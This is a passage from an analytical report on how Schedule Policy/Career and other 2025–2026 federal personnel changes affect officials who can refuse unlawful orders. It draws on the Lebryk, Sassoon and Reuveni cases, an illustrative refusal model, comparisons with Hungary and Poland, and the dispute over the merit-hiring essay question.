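| Gallo and Lewis | Competence | Concerns campaign and party appointees, whom the schedule's rules exclude |
| Spenkuch, Teso and Xu | Competence, and indirectly responsiveness | The officers kept their job protection throughout |
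| Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco | Competence | New mayors replaced school staff on a large scale |
| Kim and Kellough | Competence and responsiveness | Records opinions, in states that mostly spared existing employees |
| Goehring | Responsiveness | Concerns one state and one governor |
| Mississippi survey | Willingness to object | Asked personnel directors, not the employees themselves |

The Mississippi figures are weak evidence. Most of the personnel directors surveyed did not say that at-will employment silences people, and those who did were judging other people's behavior. An official's willingness to refuse an order also depends on things that surveys of personnel directors don't cover, such as whether a lawyer's opinion supports her, whether colleagues would refuse too, and how easily her superiors could bypass her.

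## How fear of dismissal affects officials who can block an order

Since January 2025, several officials have refused orders they thought illegal, and their letters, emails and court papers are better evidence than the state surveys. The best-documented refusals took place before Trump had converted any jobs, so they show how the threat of removal affects officials most of whom were still formally protected.

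### Replacement, compliance in advance and silence

The power to dismiss an official who can block an order can help the order through. A superior can remove the official who refused and give her task to someone else. Fear of dismissal can also make officials comply without any further dismissals. An official who has seen a colleague dismissed may sign the next order, or drop an objection she would once have raised. The mass dismissals of 2025 gave officials many such examples.

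Fear of dismissal can also keep officials silent. An official who sees a legal problem often writes a memo about it or tells her superiors, an inspector general or Congress. If giving such warnings puts officials' jobs at risk, even superiors who would have welcomed the warnings stop getting them, and the public may learn of the problem late or never.

Replacement leaves a trace because someone loses a post. The other two effects usually don't, so they are easy to underestimate and also easy to allege without evidence.

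Critics believe the schedule is meant to frighten officials. The Government Accountability Project quotes Russell Vought, who now directs the Office of Management and Budget, as saying before the 2024 election that he wanted bureaucrats "to be traumatically affected". The administration describes the purpose as accountability. Both sides expect the risk of dismissal to change what officials do, but they disagree about which orders officials will let through as a result.

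### A model of refusal

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. An official who complies with an order may suffer in conscience and run a legal risk, such as a lawsuit or the loss of her license to practice law. Call this cost C. If she refuses, there is a chance p that her superiors dismiss her, and dismissal would cause her a loss L. She refuses when

C > p × L

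Suppose that complying with an order would be as bad for an official as losing $60,000, and that dismissal would cost her $300,000 in pay and pension. She refuses as long as the chance of dismissal is below 20 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, her expected loss from refusing is $30,000, so she refuses. If it is 50 percent, her expected loss is $150,000, so she complies, even though her opinion of the order has not changed.

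A higher risk of dismissal lowers the share of officials who refuse an order, but some will still refuse because officials differ in their consciences and their savings. Suppose an order needs four approvals, for example from a lawyer, a budget officer, a grants officer and a payments official. If each refuses independently with probability r, the order passes with probability (1 - r)⁴. If fear lowers r from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance that the order passes rises from 24 percent to 66 percent.

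This calculation assumes that officials decide independently and that a refusal is final, but both assumptions often fail. Officials talk to each other and read the same legal opinions, so their decisions are related. If all four always decide alike, four approvals are no harder to get than one. A superior can also replace an official who refuses and ask the successor. The table shows how much each of these affects the result, allowing one replacement at each post and assuming that successors are as likely to refuse as the people they replaced.

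| Chance that each official refuses | Passes, independent decisions | Passes, all four decide alike | Passes, independent decisions with one replacement per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 24% | 70% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 90% | 96% |

Allowing one replacement per post raises the order's chance of being carried out about as much as lowering r from 0.3 to 0.1 does, even if no one has become more afraid. The effect is probably larger, since a superior who picks the successor will look for someone willing. But replacing people takes time, and a court or Congress may step in before the superior has finished.

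The model also leaves out officials who want to stop an order as well as avoid taking part in it. They have an additional reason to refuse, but it weakens if they expect a successor to sign promptly.

### David Lebryk and the Treasury payments

In January 2025, David Lebryk was the senior career official at the Treasury and oversaw the system that makes most of the government's payments. He also ran the department for a few days while the new secretary awaited confirmation. Four days after the inauguration, the incoming secretary's chief of staff, Daniel Katz, asked the Treasury to pause payments from a health program of USAID, the foreign aid agency, so that the State Department could check them against Trump's freeze on aid. Katz added the words "to the extent permitted by law". He also wanted Thomas Krause to have access to the system. Krause led the Treasury team of the Department of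 Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk.

Lebryk replied that he did not believe the Treasury had the authority to stop a payment that another agency had certified. He suggested that the State Department withdraw the payments, and he warned of possible personal liability. Krause answered that Lebryk should consider "an equal alternative liability". Polantz and Mattingly reported this exchange for CNN in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*, citing a source who described the emails. In terms of the model, Lebryk was referring to the personal risk of complying and Krause to the personal risk of refusing.

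Lebryk left the following week. In an interview with Michigan Public, *Federal employee of the year awarded to retired Treasury Department official* (2025), he said that he had considered the requests unwise and illegal and had refused them. No one told him he was fired, but it was clear to him that he had to go. The Treasury called his account a "mischaracterization" and gave no details.

Krause then took over the duties of Lebryk's career post. He had joined the Treasury as a consultant, and consultants may not supervise staff or make final policy decisions. So on February 13, less than three weeks after the refusal, the department gave him a temporary political appointment under Schedule C, according to *Opinion and Order* (Vargas, 2025), Judge Jeannette Vargas's ruling in a lawsuit by 19 states.

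The refusal blocked one method of stopping the money, but the health program's payments had stopped anyway by early February, under the 90-day pause in Trump's order. DOGE staff also got restricted access to the payment system. Career staff gave Marko Elez, the team's engineer, a monitored laptop and meant to let him view data without changing it. They later found that they had mistakenly given him permission to change one database. Elez had opened that database only once, under supervision, before he resigned.

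Vargas barred the team from the systems in February because of the risk to confidential data, but she declined to forbid the Treasury from developing ways to halt payments. In May she let named team members in once they completed training, as Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative legal blog, reported. A judge dismissed the lawsuit in September 2026, after the DOGE program had ended. Moore (2026) writes in *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended*, an article on a conservative news site, that the states' claims about withheld payments lacked evidence. Supporters of the administration can reasonably say that the danger was exaggerated, but Lebryk's objection, the staff's precautions and the injunction may have kept it from materializing.

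### The prosecutors in the Adams case

On February 10, 2025, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to seek the dismissal of corruption charges against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove wrote that the department had decided this "without assessing the strength of the evidence", as quoted by Lawfare, a legal affairs site. He argued that the prosecution was tainted by politics and kept Adams from helping the federal government with immigration and violent crime. His instructions allowed the department to bring the charges again later.

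Danielle Sassoon, an experienced prosecutor who had been running the office for three weeks, refused. In her letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she wrote that she could not make either argument to a judge in good faith. She objected that Adams would receive leniency because he held an office useful to the administration, and that he would govern under the threat of a revived prosecution. She also asked Bondi for a meeting. She resigned on February 13, and two officials from the department's public integrity section quit the same day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Manhattan US attorney and DOJ officials resign* (2025).

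Bove accepted her resignation that day. In his reply, *Letter from Acting Deputy Attorney General Emil Bove III* (2025), he put two of her subordinates on paid leave pending investigations and transferred the case to Washington. One of them, Scotten, later resigned and explained why in *Resignation letter from Assistant U.S. Attorney*. Reuters reported that Bove gave the lawyers of the public integrity section an hour to decide who would sign the motion to dismiss, and that a veteran prosecutor volunteered to sign it to take the pressure off his colleagues. In April Judge Dale Ho dismissed the charges permanently, so the department could no longer revive them.

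The refusals came close together. The trial prosecutors had read Sassoon's letter to Bondi and, according to Bove, were also unwilling to file the motion. They were not deterred by fear of dismissal, even though Bondi had announced a few days earlier that lawyers who declined to sign briefs because of their personal views could lose their jobs.

The cluster still did not block the motion, because no particular person had to sign it. If any one of ten lawyers can sign, and each would independently refuse with probability 0.7, there is still a 97 percent chance that at least one agrees. Requiring a signature is therefore a weak check when many people can provide it, even if most of them object. The volunteer's reported motive also shows how fear can produce compliance, since he seems to have been afraid for other people's jobs.

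### Erez Reuveni at the Justice Department

Erez Reuveni had worked at the Justice Department for nearly 15 years and had defended the entry restrictions of Trump's first term. In March 2025 his superiors made him acting deputy director of the office that handles immigration lawsuits. His account is in the Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Erez Reuveni* (2025), which his lawyers sent to Congress and two watchdogs.

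On April 4, Reuveni told a federal judge that the government had deported a Maryland resident, Kilmar Abrego Garcia, to El Salvador by mistake. An immigration judge had forbidden that deportation in 2019, and an immigration official had already admitted an "administrative error" in a sworn statement. The same evening, Reuveni's superiors sent him a draft appeal on the grounds that Abrego Garcia belonged to a terrorist organization and had therefore lost his protection. Reuveni objected that the government had no evidence for this in the court record, had not argued it before the judge, and had the law wrong.

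Reuveni refused again in a phone call at about 1:20 a.m. The department filed the brief at 1:41 with someone else's signature. It put him on leave less than seven hours later and fired him without notice on April 11. The day before, the Supreme Court had noted that the government acknowledged the deportation was illegal.

Republicans on the Senate Judiciary Committee dispute much of Reuveni's wider account, in which he alleges that senior officials planned to defy court orders. The *Majority's Analysis of the Minority's Summary of Documents* (2025), from Senator Grassley's office, argues that his emails show ordinary legal debate, which officials would not have bothered with if they intended to ignore the courts. It points out that Reuveni signed briefs stating that the government had complied with orders in another deportation case, and adds that two immigration courts had found Abrego Garcia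 to be a gang member.

The signed briefs are a fair reason for caution about the alleged plan, though a lawyer may sign a brief on assurances he later doubts. They do not refute his objections to the brief he refused to sign. The legal point in dispute was whether a man had lost his protection against deportation, and a finding of gang membership does not by itself show that.

Reuveni's disclosure contains the most direct evidence on officials' silence. For about three weeks he had asked other agencies whether they were obeying court orders. On April 1, he says, a superior told him to stop emailing their lawyers about one of the cases and to use the phone where possible. Reuveni thought the aim was to avoid creating documents that the public could later request. If he is right, his superiors still heard the warning but wanted to leave less public evidence of it.

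Other people have made allegations after leaving their jobs. A former Justice Department lawyer said the administration had pressed its attorneys to investigate universities over antisemitism without a factual or legal basis, according to CBS News' *Former DOJ lawyer alleges Trump administration abused investigative process* (2026). The department denied the allegation, according to the Dominican Republic Post's *US Justice Department denies whistleblower claims on anti-Semitism probes* (2026). In Law360's *Ex-FBI Analyst Says Bove Ordered Illegal Protester Probe*, a former FBI employee accuses Bove, now a federal appeals judge, of directing an illegal investigation of protesters.

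This is what one would expect if serving officials were afraid to speak, but it is weak evidence, because serving officials can report problems confidentially and former ones may have grievances. Fear is even harder to detect among those who stayed and said nothing. Talking Points Memo's *How Trump's DOJ Purges Derailed The Cava Cash Case* links the end of an investigation of Tom Homan, Trump's border adviser, to purges at the Justice Department, but it relies on heavily redacted emails.

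### What the schedule adds

None of these officials lost a job through Schedule F or its successor, and neither did the officials in two episodes at USAID in early 2025. A career official there withdrew a directive against dozens of senior colleagues, calling it illegal, and the administration promptly put him on leave, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). Two security chiefs who at first refused to hand over classified material were also put on leave, Fortune (2025) reported.

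Paid leave explains much of this speed. It is not one of the five measures covered by chapter 75, so an agency can impose it without the notice or right of appeal that comes with a removal. Bove wrote in his letter that the two prosecutors' leave was "not a disciplinary or adverse action". When an order needs a signature that day, putting an official on paid leave takes them out of the decision just as dismissal would.

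The schedule therefore does little to help an administration sideline a known opponent. It would probably not have covered Lebryk, because the regulation excludes Senior Executive Service posts. This is the best reason to doubt that the schedule changes much for officials at the top of an agency who can block an order.

It changes more in what happens afterwards. Reuveni could appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) and ask for his job back, while a converted official cannot. In the model, this raises the loss from dismissal. Suppose the official who would pay $60,000 to avoid complying faces a 30 percent chance of dismissal. If she has an even chance of winning back her job and her pay, her expected loss is $45,000, and she refuses. Without an appeal it is $90,000, and she signs. (This ignores the strain of a long case, which would make the appeal worth less to her.)

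Even protected officials cannot be sure of an appeal if the administration dismisses them under Article II of the Constitution. According to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Case Report* (2026), an agency cannot end a case merely by citing Article II, but the board also found that it could not constitutionally apply the job protections to certain employees. *Maurene Comey's Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin* (Bednar, 2026) describes a federal judge's ruling that such removals fall outside the board's jurisdiction. An agency that relies on Article II therefore has to defend a contested constitutional theory. If the official has been moved to Schedule Policy/Career, the agency can instead point to the position's listing there, as long as the courts uphold the schedule.

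Conversion may also make it riskier for government lawyers to give warnings. A lawyer normally has to keep a client's secrets, but the Government Accountability Project argues in its lawsuit that the whistleblower statutes are what permit government lawyers in Washington to disclose wrongdoing. If that is correct, a lawyer who has lost the protection of those statutes might risk her license as well as her job by disclosing wrongdoing, and it would be safer for her to resign without explaining why.

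The schedule also covers people whose departure would attract less attention. Lebryk's and Sassoon's departures made national news, which hurt the administration politically. They could also leave more easily than most. Lebryk had spent more than 35 years at the Treasury and could retire, and Sassoon had clerked for a Supreme Court justice, which law firms value highly. The head of a regional grants office, with a mortgage and no obvious private employer, has more to lose by refusing. The known cases probably overstate how willing officials are to refuse, because those who comply rarely attract public attention.

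### Hungary and Poland

After Viktor Orbán's party won a two-thirds majority in 2010, Hungary's parliament introduced a purer form of dismissal at will, letting central government offices dismiss officials with notice but without reasons. The Constitutional Court struck the provision down in February 2011, reasoning in part that such officials are too exposed to pressure from their superiors to work impartially. But it left the provision in force until the end of May, so the power lasted almost eleven months. Parliament then made "loss of confidence" a ground for dismissal, which gives officials a reason, but a very broad one.

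In *K.M.C. v. Hungary* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights found that Hungary had violated a civil servant's right of access to a court. Her office had dismissed her in September 2010 without giving a reason. She could in theory have sued, but the court held that she could not seriously contest a decision whose grounds she did not know.

That ruling does not bind the United States, but a converted American official would have a similar problem if she claimed that her agency dismissed her for her political beliefs. The termination letter does not have to give a reason, so she would have to work out the real one herself and then prove it.

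Poland's change covered jobs closer to those in the American schedule. In December 2015, soon after the Law and Justice party took power, parliament passed a law abolishing open competitions for about 1,600 senior civil service posts, including department directors and their deputies. The law also made the people in those posts removable at any time. Existing officials' contracts ended about a month after it took effect unless they received new terms. Their subordinates kept ordinary protection.

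The Polish law made officials easy to replace from the start, because a minister only had to let their contracts run out. Trump's order left converted officials in their posts, and no dismissals were publicly known, so any early effect on gatekeepers would have been mainly that they complied and kept quiet. In Poland, the power to remove senior officials also outlasted the party that wanted it. The coalition that replaced Law and Justice in December 2023 inherited that power over all senior officials, including those Law and Justice had appointed.

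Hungary and Poland show how governments design such laws and how courts respond. They help much less in estimating the effect on refusals, because an official who decides to sign rather than refuse leaves no more evidence of that choice there than in the United States.

### Telling lawful orders from unlawful ones

Everything that lets an official block an unlawful order also lets her block a lawful one. Bove made this argument to Sassoon, writing that she had no authority to substitute her policy judgment for that of an elected president and a Senate-confirmed attorney general. He recalled that when President Biden traded the imprisoned arms dealer Viktor Bout for an American held in Russia, a prosecutor from the same office filed the necessary motion regardless of anyone's personal views. Sassoon had already argued that the trade was a bargain between two countries, while Adams was offering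 official help in exchange for a personal benefit.

The model supports part of Bove's concern. If an order needs four approvals and each official wrongly refuses 5 percent of lawful orders, 19 percent of lawful orders fail. Suppose that fear lowers this refusal rate to 1 percent, and lowers the rate for unlawful orders from 30 to 10 percent. If five out of 100 orders are unlawful, about 14 more lawful orders and about two more unlawful ones would pass.

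Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from blocking a lawful order or carrying out an unlawful one, and on how many orders are unlawful. A president can usually rewrite a blocked lawful order or pursue the same goal another way, while some unlawful acts are very hard to reverse, such as sending a man to a foreign prison. But a president's term lasts only four years, and officials who know this can defeat a policy just by being slow.

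The cases suggest some ways to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. An official with a real legal objection can normally name the rule she thinks the order would break. Lebryk named a limit on the Treasury's authority, and Reuveni named gaps in the evidence and a rule about new arguments on appeal. An official who objects only to the method can often suggest a lawful way to get the same result, as Lebryk did when he proposed that the State Department withdraw the payments. An official's record is also relevant. Reuveni had defended immigration policies under presidents of both parties, so a general dislike of Trump's policies does not easily explain his refusal.

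These signs are helpful but easy to imitate, since someone who wants to obstruct a policy can also cite a statute and propose a slower alternative. They are also mixed in Sassoon's case. Federal rules let prosecutors dismiss charges with a judge's permission, which judges rarely refuse. Sassoon argued that the reasons given for this dismissal were improper and that she could not honestly defend them. According to Bove, she also suggested that Trump pardon Adams instead, which would have been lawful. Bove took this as a wish to avoid an unpleasant duty, but she may equally have been offering a route that did not require her to tell a judge something she did not believe. Judge Ho's ruling did not fully vindicate either of them, since he ended the prosecution but rejected the terms Bove had wanted.

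In a close case, someone other than the official and her superior has to decide whether the order was lawful. A court can do so if the order harms someone who can sue, though perhaps only after the order has taken effect. If a protected official challenges her removal, the MSPB can also decide, and it can rule against her if she was merely obstructing a lawful policy. For a converted official, her agency's general counsel decides instead of the MSPB, but the general counsel's office may have approved the order.

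## Dismissals by other routes and the choice of successors

By the time Trump converted the first jobs in June 2026, his administration had dismissed, laid off or bought out far more people than held those jobs. OPM director Kupor said in November 2025 that about 317,000 employees had left the government that year and about 68,000 had joined it. The workforce shrank from 2.3 million in January 2025 to roughly 2.1 million at the end of the year. About forty employees left in 2025 for every official converted in June 2026, though many of those who left would have retired or resigned anyway.

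| Route | Legal basis | People affected | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid resignation | The employee's consent | About 154,000 | A judge let the offer proceed |
| Probationary dismissal | Weak protection for new employees | About 25,000 | OPM's directive was unlawful, but no one got a job back in the final ruling |
| Layoff | Rules in Title 5 for abolishing jobs | About 10,000 notices at Health and Human Services alone | The Supreme Court let the general order take effect |
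| Dismissal of inspectors general | The president's power to remove his own appointees | About 17 | Unlawful, but without reinstatement |
| Dismissal of prosecutors and agents | Article II of the Constitution | Dozens of publicly known cases | Unsettled |
| Removal of the MSPB chair and the head of OSC | Article II, against statutes that require a cause | 2 | Appeals courts let both removals stand |

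### Resignations, probationary employees and layoffs

The largest of these programs needed no dismissals. In late January 2025, OPM emailed most federal employees an offer that let them resign, stop working soon afterwards and stay on the payroll until the end of September. Unions sued, but Judge George O'Toole in Boston found in February that they lacked standing, meaning they had not shown an injury of their own that he could remedy. An employee who accepts such an offer leaves voluntarily, so the agency does not have to prove cause and the employee normally has nothing to appeal. But the agency does not choose who leaves, and it is likely to lose people who are close to retirement or have good offers elsewhere.

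Probationary employees were the easiest to dismiss, because most have served for less than a year and can appeal only on narrow grounds. On January 20, 2025, OPM told agencies to list all of them and decide promptly whether to keep them. Agencies dismissed about 25,000 in the following weeks, many with a standard letter citing poor performance. OPM then revised its memo to state that it was "not directing" any particular dismissals, according to CBS News' *Trump administration revises directive to federal agencies on mass firings*. OPM said the decision had always belonged to the agencies.

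Judge William Alsup in San Francisco rejected that. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he described OPM's conduct as an unlawful "usurpation" of other agencies' authority to hire and fire their own staff. He confirmed this in his final ruling in September 2025 but did not order reinstatement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump HR Office Illegally Directed Worker Firings, Judge Rules*. He wrote that the Supreme Court had made clear it would overrule such orders and that many of the employees had found other work. The unions had won on the question of who may dismiss federal employees, but after seven months the ruling was of almost no use to the employees concerned.

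A layoff abolishes the job itself. The agency must rank the remaining staff by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings, and give notice to those at the bottom. These rules make it hard to single out one person in a large office, though an agency can get around them by abolishing a small office entirely.

In February 2025, Executive Order 14210 directed agencies to prepare large layoffs. Judge Susan Illston blocked the order, and the Department of Justice (2025) asked the Supreme Court to suspend her injunction. The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) did so on July 8, finding that the government would probably show that the order was lawful. But it expressed no view on any individual agency's plan, so opponents had to challenge the plans separately.

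Agencies sent about 4,000 more layoff notices during the government shutdown of October 2025. Congress cancelled those layoffs in the law that reopened the government, which was the clearest reversal of any of the cuts. The unions and the administration later reached a settlement in principle in the related lawsuit, subject to the Justice Department's approval, according to Law360's *Unions, Feds Reach Deal In Gov't Shutdown Layoffs Suit*.

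### Inspectors general, prosecutors and agents

Inspectors general audit and investigate the agencies they work in. On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". They are presidential appointees, not career officials, and a president may remove them. But he must first give Congress 30 days' notice with detailed reasons, and Trump had given no notice. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law. She declined to reinstate the inspectors general who had sued, because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

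The administration argued that Congress could not limit the president's power to remove inspectors general by requiring notice. Even if the notice rule is valid, it can only delay a dismissal and reveal the reasons for it. The dismissals also matter to officials moved into Schedule Policy/Career, because OPM lists inspectors general among those to whom these officials can still report wrongdoing. An inspector general whose predecessor was dismissed without explanation may be more cautious about which reports to pursue.

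The law fully protected the jobs of career prosecutors and FBI agents, so the administration relied on the Constitution to dismiss them. On January 27, 2025, the acting attorney general dismissed more than a dozen prosecutors who had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, writing that he did not trust them to carry out the president's agenda faithfully. Two days later, the White House press secretary said that Trump "has the power to fire anyone within the executive branch", a remark that the Government Accountability Project quotes in its lawsuit. The FBI later dismissed agents for reasons that included kneeling at a protest in 2020.

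That lawsuit also alleges that agencies withdrew job offers made under Biden and dismissed employees who had signed letters criticizing policy, but the complaint gives no totals. The administration argues that the president is responsible for every prosecution brought in his name and must be able to trust the people who bring them. This is a serious argument about future cases, but it is less convincing as a reason to dismiss someone for a past assignment, which career prosecutors do not usually choose.

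Schedule Policy/Career is slower and more bureaucratic than these dismissals. The first placements came 499 days after the order, while a dismissal letter citing Article II takes effect the same day. But an agency that uses the schedule does not have to rely on the contested constitutional theory behind such letters.

### The officials who hear the complaints

The head of OSC and the members of MSPB have fixed terms, and the statutes allow a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 Trump dismissed Hampton Dellinger, who led OSC, and Cathy Harris, who chaired MSPB, without alleging any of these grounds. The administration argued that the restrictions were unconstitutional because both officials exercised executive power and the president must control those who do.

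While Dellinger was back at work under a court order, he asked MSPB to reinstate fired probationary employees, and on March 5 it told the Department of Agriculture to take back nearly 6,000 of them for 45 days. The same day, an appeals court let Trump remove Dellinger while the case continued, and Dellinger then dropped his lawsuit. OSC closed the probationary employees' complaints in April. The system created in 1978 had worked for them about as Congress intended for a few weeks, until its leadership changed.

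Harris also returned to work, until the Supreme Court let her removal take effect while her case continued. In December 2025 a federal appeals court ruled against her. Because another member had retired, MSPB spent several months without the two members it needs to decide appeals from its judges' rulings. The Senate confirmed a new member in October 2025.

The delay has ended, but a protected official who appeals to MSPB still puts her case before members whom the president has shown he is willing to dismiss. That does not make any particular ruling biased, but it does make the difference between protected and converted officials smaller than their statutory rights suggest.

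Jamieson Greer became acting special counsel at OSC. Trump nominated Paul Ingrassia for the permanent post, but according to Government Executive's *Political Appointees*, the nomination had already failed when Ingrassia took a senior job at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing.

### Cutting costs or removing opponents

Most of the people who left in 2025 were probably not targeted for their opinions. Replacing opponents with supporters requires filling their jobs, and the administration mostly did not. Executive Order 14210 limited agencies to one hire for every four people who left. By Kupor's figures, the actual ratio was nearly one to five. The probationary dismissals also fit a search for quick savings, because agencies selected people by length of service, which has little to do with politics.

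The dismissals of the prosecutors look quite different, because officials picked named individuals over the cases they had worked on and gave lack of trust as the reason. They dismissed only a dozen people, so the purpose cannot have been to save on salaries.

Many dismissals fall between cost-cutting and political removal. An agency can save money by closing an office and choose that office because its work is unwelcome, and a layoff notice would not show which motive came first. About 200 former Justice Department employees, for example, said that the department was pushing out career staff who worked on civil rights. Ascher and Harris (2025), in *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem*, argue that the layoffs and the pressure to resign were largely designed to get around protections against arbitrary and political dismissal.

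The number of political appointees grew while the career workforce shrank. *The Politicization of Federal Leadership*, by the Partnership for Public Service, reports that the government has its largest political workforce in at least 40 years and its smallest career senior leadership in at least 25. The group counted 1,835 Schedule C appointees. Cost-cutting alone would not explain the increase in appointees, but an elected president's wish for closer control or for loyal staff would.

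### Merit hiring and the successor to a converted official

Before he became vice president, J.D. Vance said he would advise Trump to dismiss civil servants and "replace them with our people", as the Government Accountability Project notes. The rules for Schedule Policy/Career do not openly allow that. Yona (2026) reports in *Executive Order Strips Protections From More Career Federal Workers* that Trump promised in his June order to fill vacancies on a "non-partisan" basis. By contrast, OPM treats Schedules C and G as political in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Schedule Policy/Career Questions*.

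| | Schedule Policy/Career | Schedule C | Schedule G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Career policy posts | Confidential or policy-determining political posts | Policy-making or policy-advocating political posts |
| Selection | Merit hiring | Political appointment | Political appointment, coordinated with the White House |
| When the president changes | Expected to stay | Expected to leave | Expected to leave |
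| Dismissal | At will | At will | At will |

An agency that dismissed the grants official from the earlier example would therefore have to choose her successor on merit. But political appointees have gained influence over merit hiring too. When Trump extended the hiring freeze in 2025, he required leaders appointed by the president to approve any hiring, according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Freeze Extended; OPM Deemphasizes Essay Importance in Hiring*. The White House said this would keep the workforce "fully aligned with administration priorities".

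Agencies have since set up hiring committees of senior leaders. Under OPM's *Guidance on Agency Leadership Involvement in Implementing the Merit Hiring Plan* (2026), these committees approve selections but must follow merit principles and lawful personnel practices. The administration can fairly say that leaders who answer for an agency's results should have a say in whom it hires. However, a committee that may reject a qualified candidate can also do so for an unrecorded political reason, which the applicant would find very difficult to prove.

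New employees in ordinary career jobs are also less secure than they were. Under an order Trump signed in April 2025, their employment ends after probation unless the agency certifies that keeping them is in the public interest. Previously, they kept their jobs if the agency did nothing. A newly hired payments official in an unconverted job now needs her superiors' approval to stay on after her first year, and she could lose it by refusing them something.

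### The application question

In May 2025, the White House and OPM issued a "Merit Hiring Plan" that added four essay questions to applications for career jobs at GS-5 and above. Some covered topics such as work ethic and efficiency. The third asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities", and asked them to pick one or two that were significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out.

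*Federal Unions Sue Over 'Loyalty Question' in Trump Hiring* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Kupor defended the essays as strictly optional. OPM had told agencies that answers were not required, no one would score them, and only the hiring manager and the agency's leadership or its delegate would read them. An OPM spokeswoman said the questions "were never meant to serve as any sort of litmus test", according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Hiring Office Walks Back Essay Questions for New Hires*. The questions were supposed to work like a cover letter.

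This defense has some merit, because career officials have to carry out lawful policies and an employer may want to know whether an applicant understands the ones she would be working on. But the question asked which policies mattered to her personally, and the people deciding whether to hire her would read her answer or see that she had left it blank. Leaving the answers unscored made political bias harder to detect, and they could still act on it just as easily.

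News From The States reported that an official said at a training session that agencies had to ask the questions but applicants did not have to answer them. At that point, the questions appeared in 849 postings, or just over 4 percent of the questionnaires on the government's jobs website. By September 2026, more than 70,000 postings had carried the question about the president's policies, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration's Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement by one of the groups representing the plaintiffs.

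Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an association of government workers, complained to OSC first, arguing that the question discriminated by political affiliation, according to PEER's *Employee groups challenge favorite EO question as agencies begin rollout*. PEER disclosed OSC's June 30, 2025 reply, which said that OPM's further guidance "resolves the concerns". OPM had not posted that guidance publicly.

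Three unions then sued in November 2025. Democracy Forward (2025), which represents them, wrote in their complaint that the question had nothing to do with merit. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO v. Kupor*, the unions argued that the question forced applicants to express political views, allowed agencies to discriminate against those whose views they disliked, and collected information that the Privacy Act protects. They relied partly on *Rutan v. Republican Party of Illinois* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that a government may not use party affiliation in hiring for ordinary public jobs.

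The case went to Judge O'Toole, who had let the paid resignations proceed. On September 11, 2026, after the question had been in use for more than a year, he blocked it while the lawsuit continues. According to AFSCME (2026), one of the unions in the case, he found that they were likely to succeed under the First Amendment. But Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge halts 'favorite EO' question on federal job applications* that the judge could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had.

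The judge reached a different result from OSC but was deciding a slightly different question, since PEER had relied on personnel law and the ruling was based on free speech. Still, OSC relied on OPM's assurances to close the complaint in a few weeks, and only an outside court tested them.

Two weeks after the ruling, OPM issued a new question. According to *Following court order, OPM replaces "favorite EO" question for jobseekers* (Wagner, 2026), it is less about applicants' politics and more about their ability to follow instructions. Any employer might ask that, and it is much easier to defend than the old one. For a gatekeeper's post, however, the answer may be more useful to a superior planning a legally doubtful order, because an obedient person with no politics might sign an illegal order that a strong supporter of the president could refuse.

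### Schedule G in use

Schedule G avoids these difficulties because its appointees are openly political. Trump created it on July 17, 2025 for posts that involve making or advocating policy and whose occupants leave with the president. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Creates New Classification of Federal Employee* (2025) presents it as filling a gap, since Schedule C covers only confidential and policy-determining posts. It adds that Schedule G will not apply to career positions or career employees.

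Bednar said in FEDmanager's *New Class of Political Appointees Created by President Trump* that most such posts would fit in Schedule C anyway, so the new schedule "feels redundant". The order's special instructions for the Department of Veterans Affairs, reprinted with the U.S. Code, require its secretary to consider whether candidates would be "suitable exponents of the President's policies" but forbid considering their party affiliation or political activity. In its *Guidance on Executive Order Creating Schedule G in the Excepted Service* (2025), OPM told all agencies not to advance any appointment without their White House liaison.

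For more than a year, no public record showed that anyone held a Schedule G post. After OPM updated its data on political appointees in early October 2026, the Partnership for Public Service's *Appointments off the books* (2026) found 25 people in Schedule G, 22 of them at Veterans Affairs. The first of them had started on August 25, 2025. The true number could be higher because the data depend on what agencies report.

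OPM did not propose a regulation for Schedule G until September 18, 2026. The Partnership for Public Service argued that, in the meantime, the schedule lacked the safeguards that apply to Schedule C. OPM must approve each Schedule C post and publish the appointing authorities in the Federal Register, and agencies may not lend Schedule C appointees to the White House. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reports OPM's reply that an executive order had established the category and that OPM had issued guidance. This reply answers the charge that the appointments had no legal basis, but does not explain why the public could not see them.

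Twenty-five people are very few beside the 1,835 in Schedule C, and they are not evidence that career staff are being replaced wholesale. They matter because they give an agency the option of dismissing a converted official, leaving her post empty and giving some of her duties to a political appointee without a merit competition. At the Treasury, Krause took over the duties of Lebryk's career post under Schedule C in much this way. The law reserves some duties for career staff but leaves many open to political appointees.

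### Willing and able successors

A superior who dismisses a gatekeeper needs a replacement who can do the job and will carry out the order. Suppose 40 people apply to run the grants office and eight could do it well. If a quarter of the applicants would sign the disputed cancellation, and willingness is unrelated to skill, about two of the eight would be suitable.

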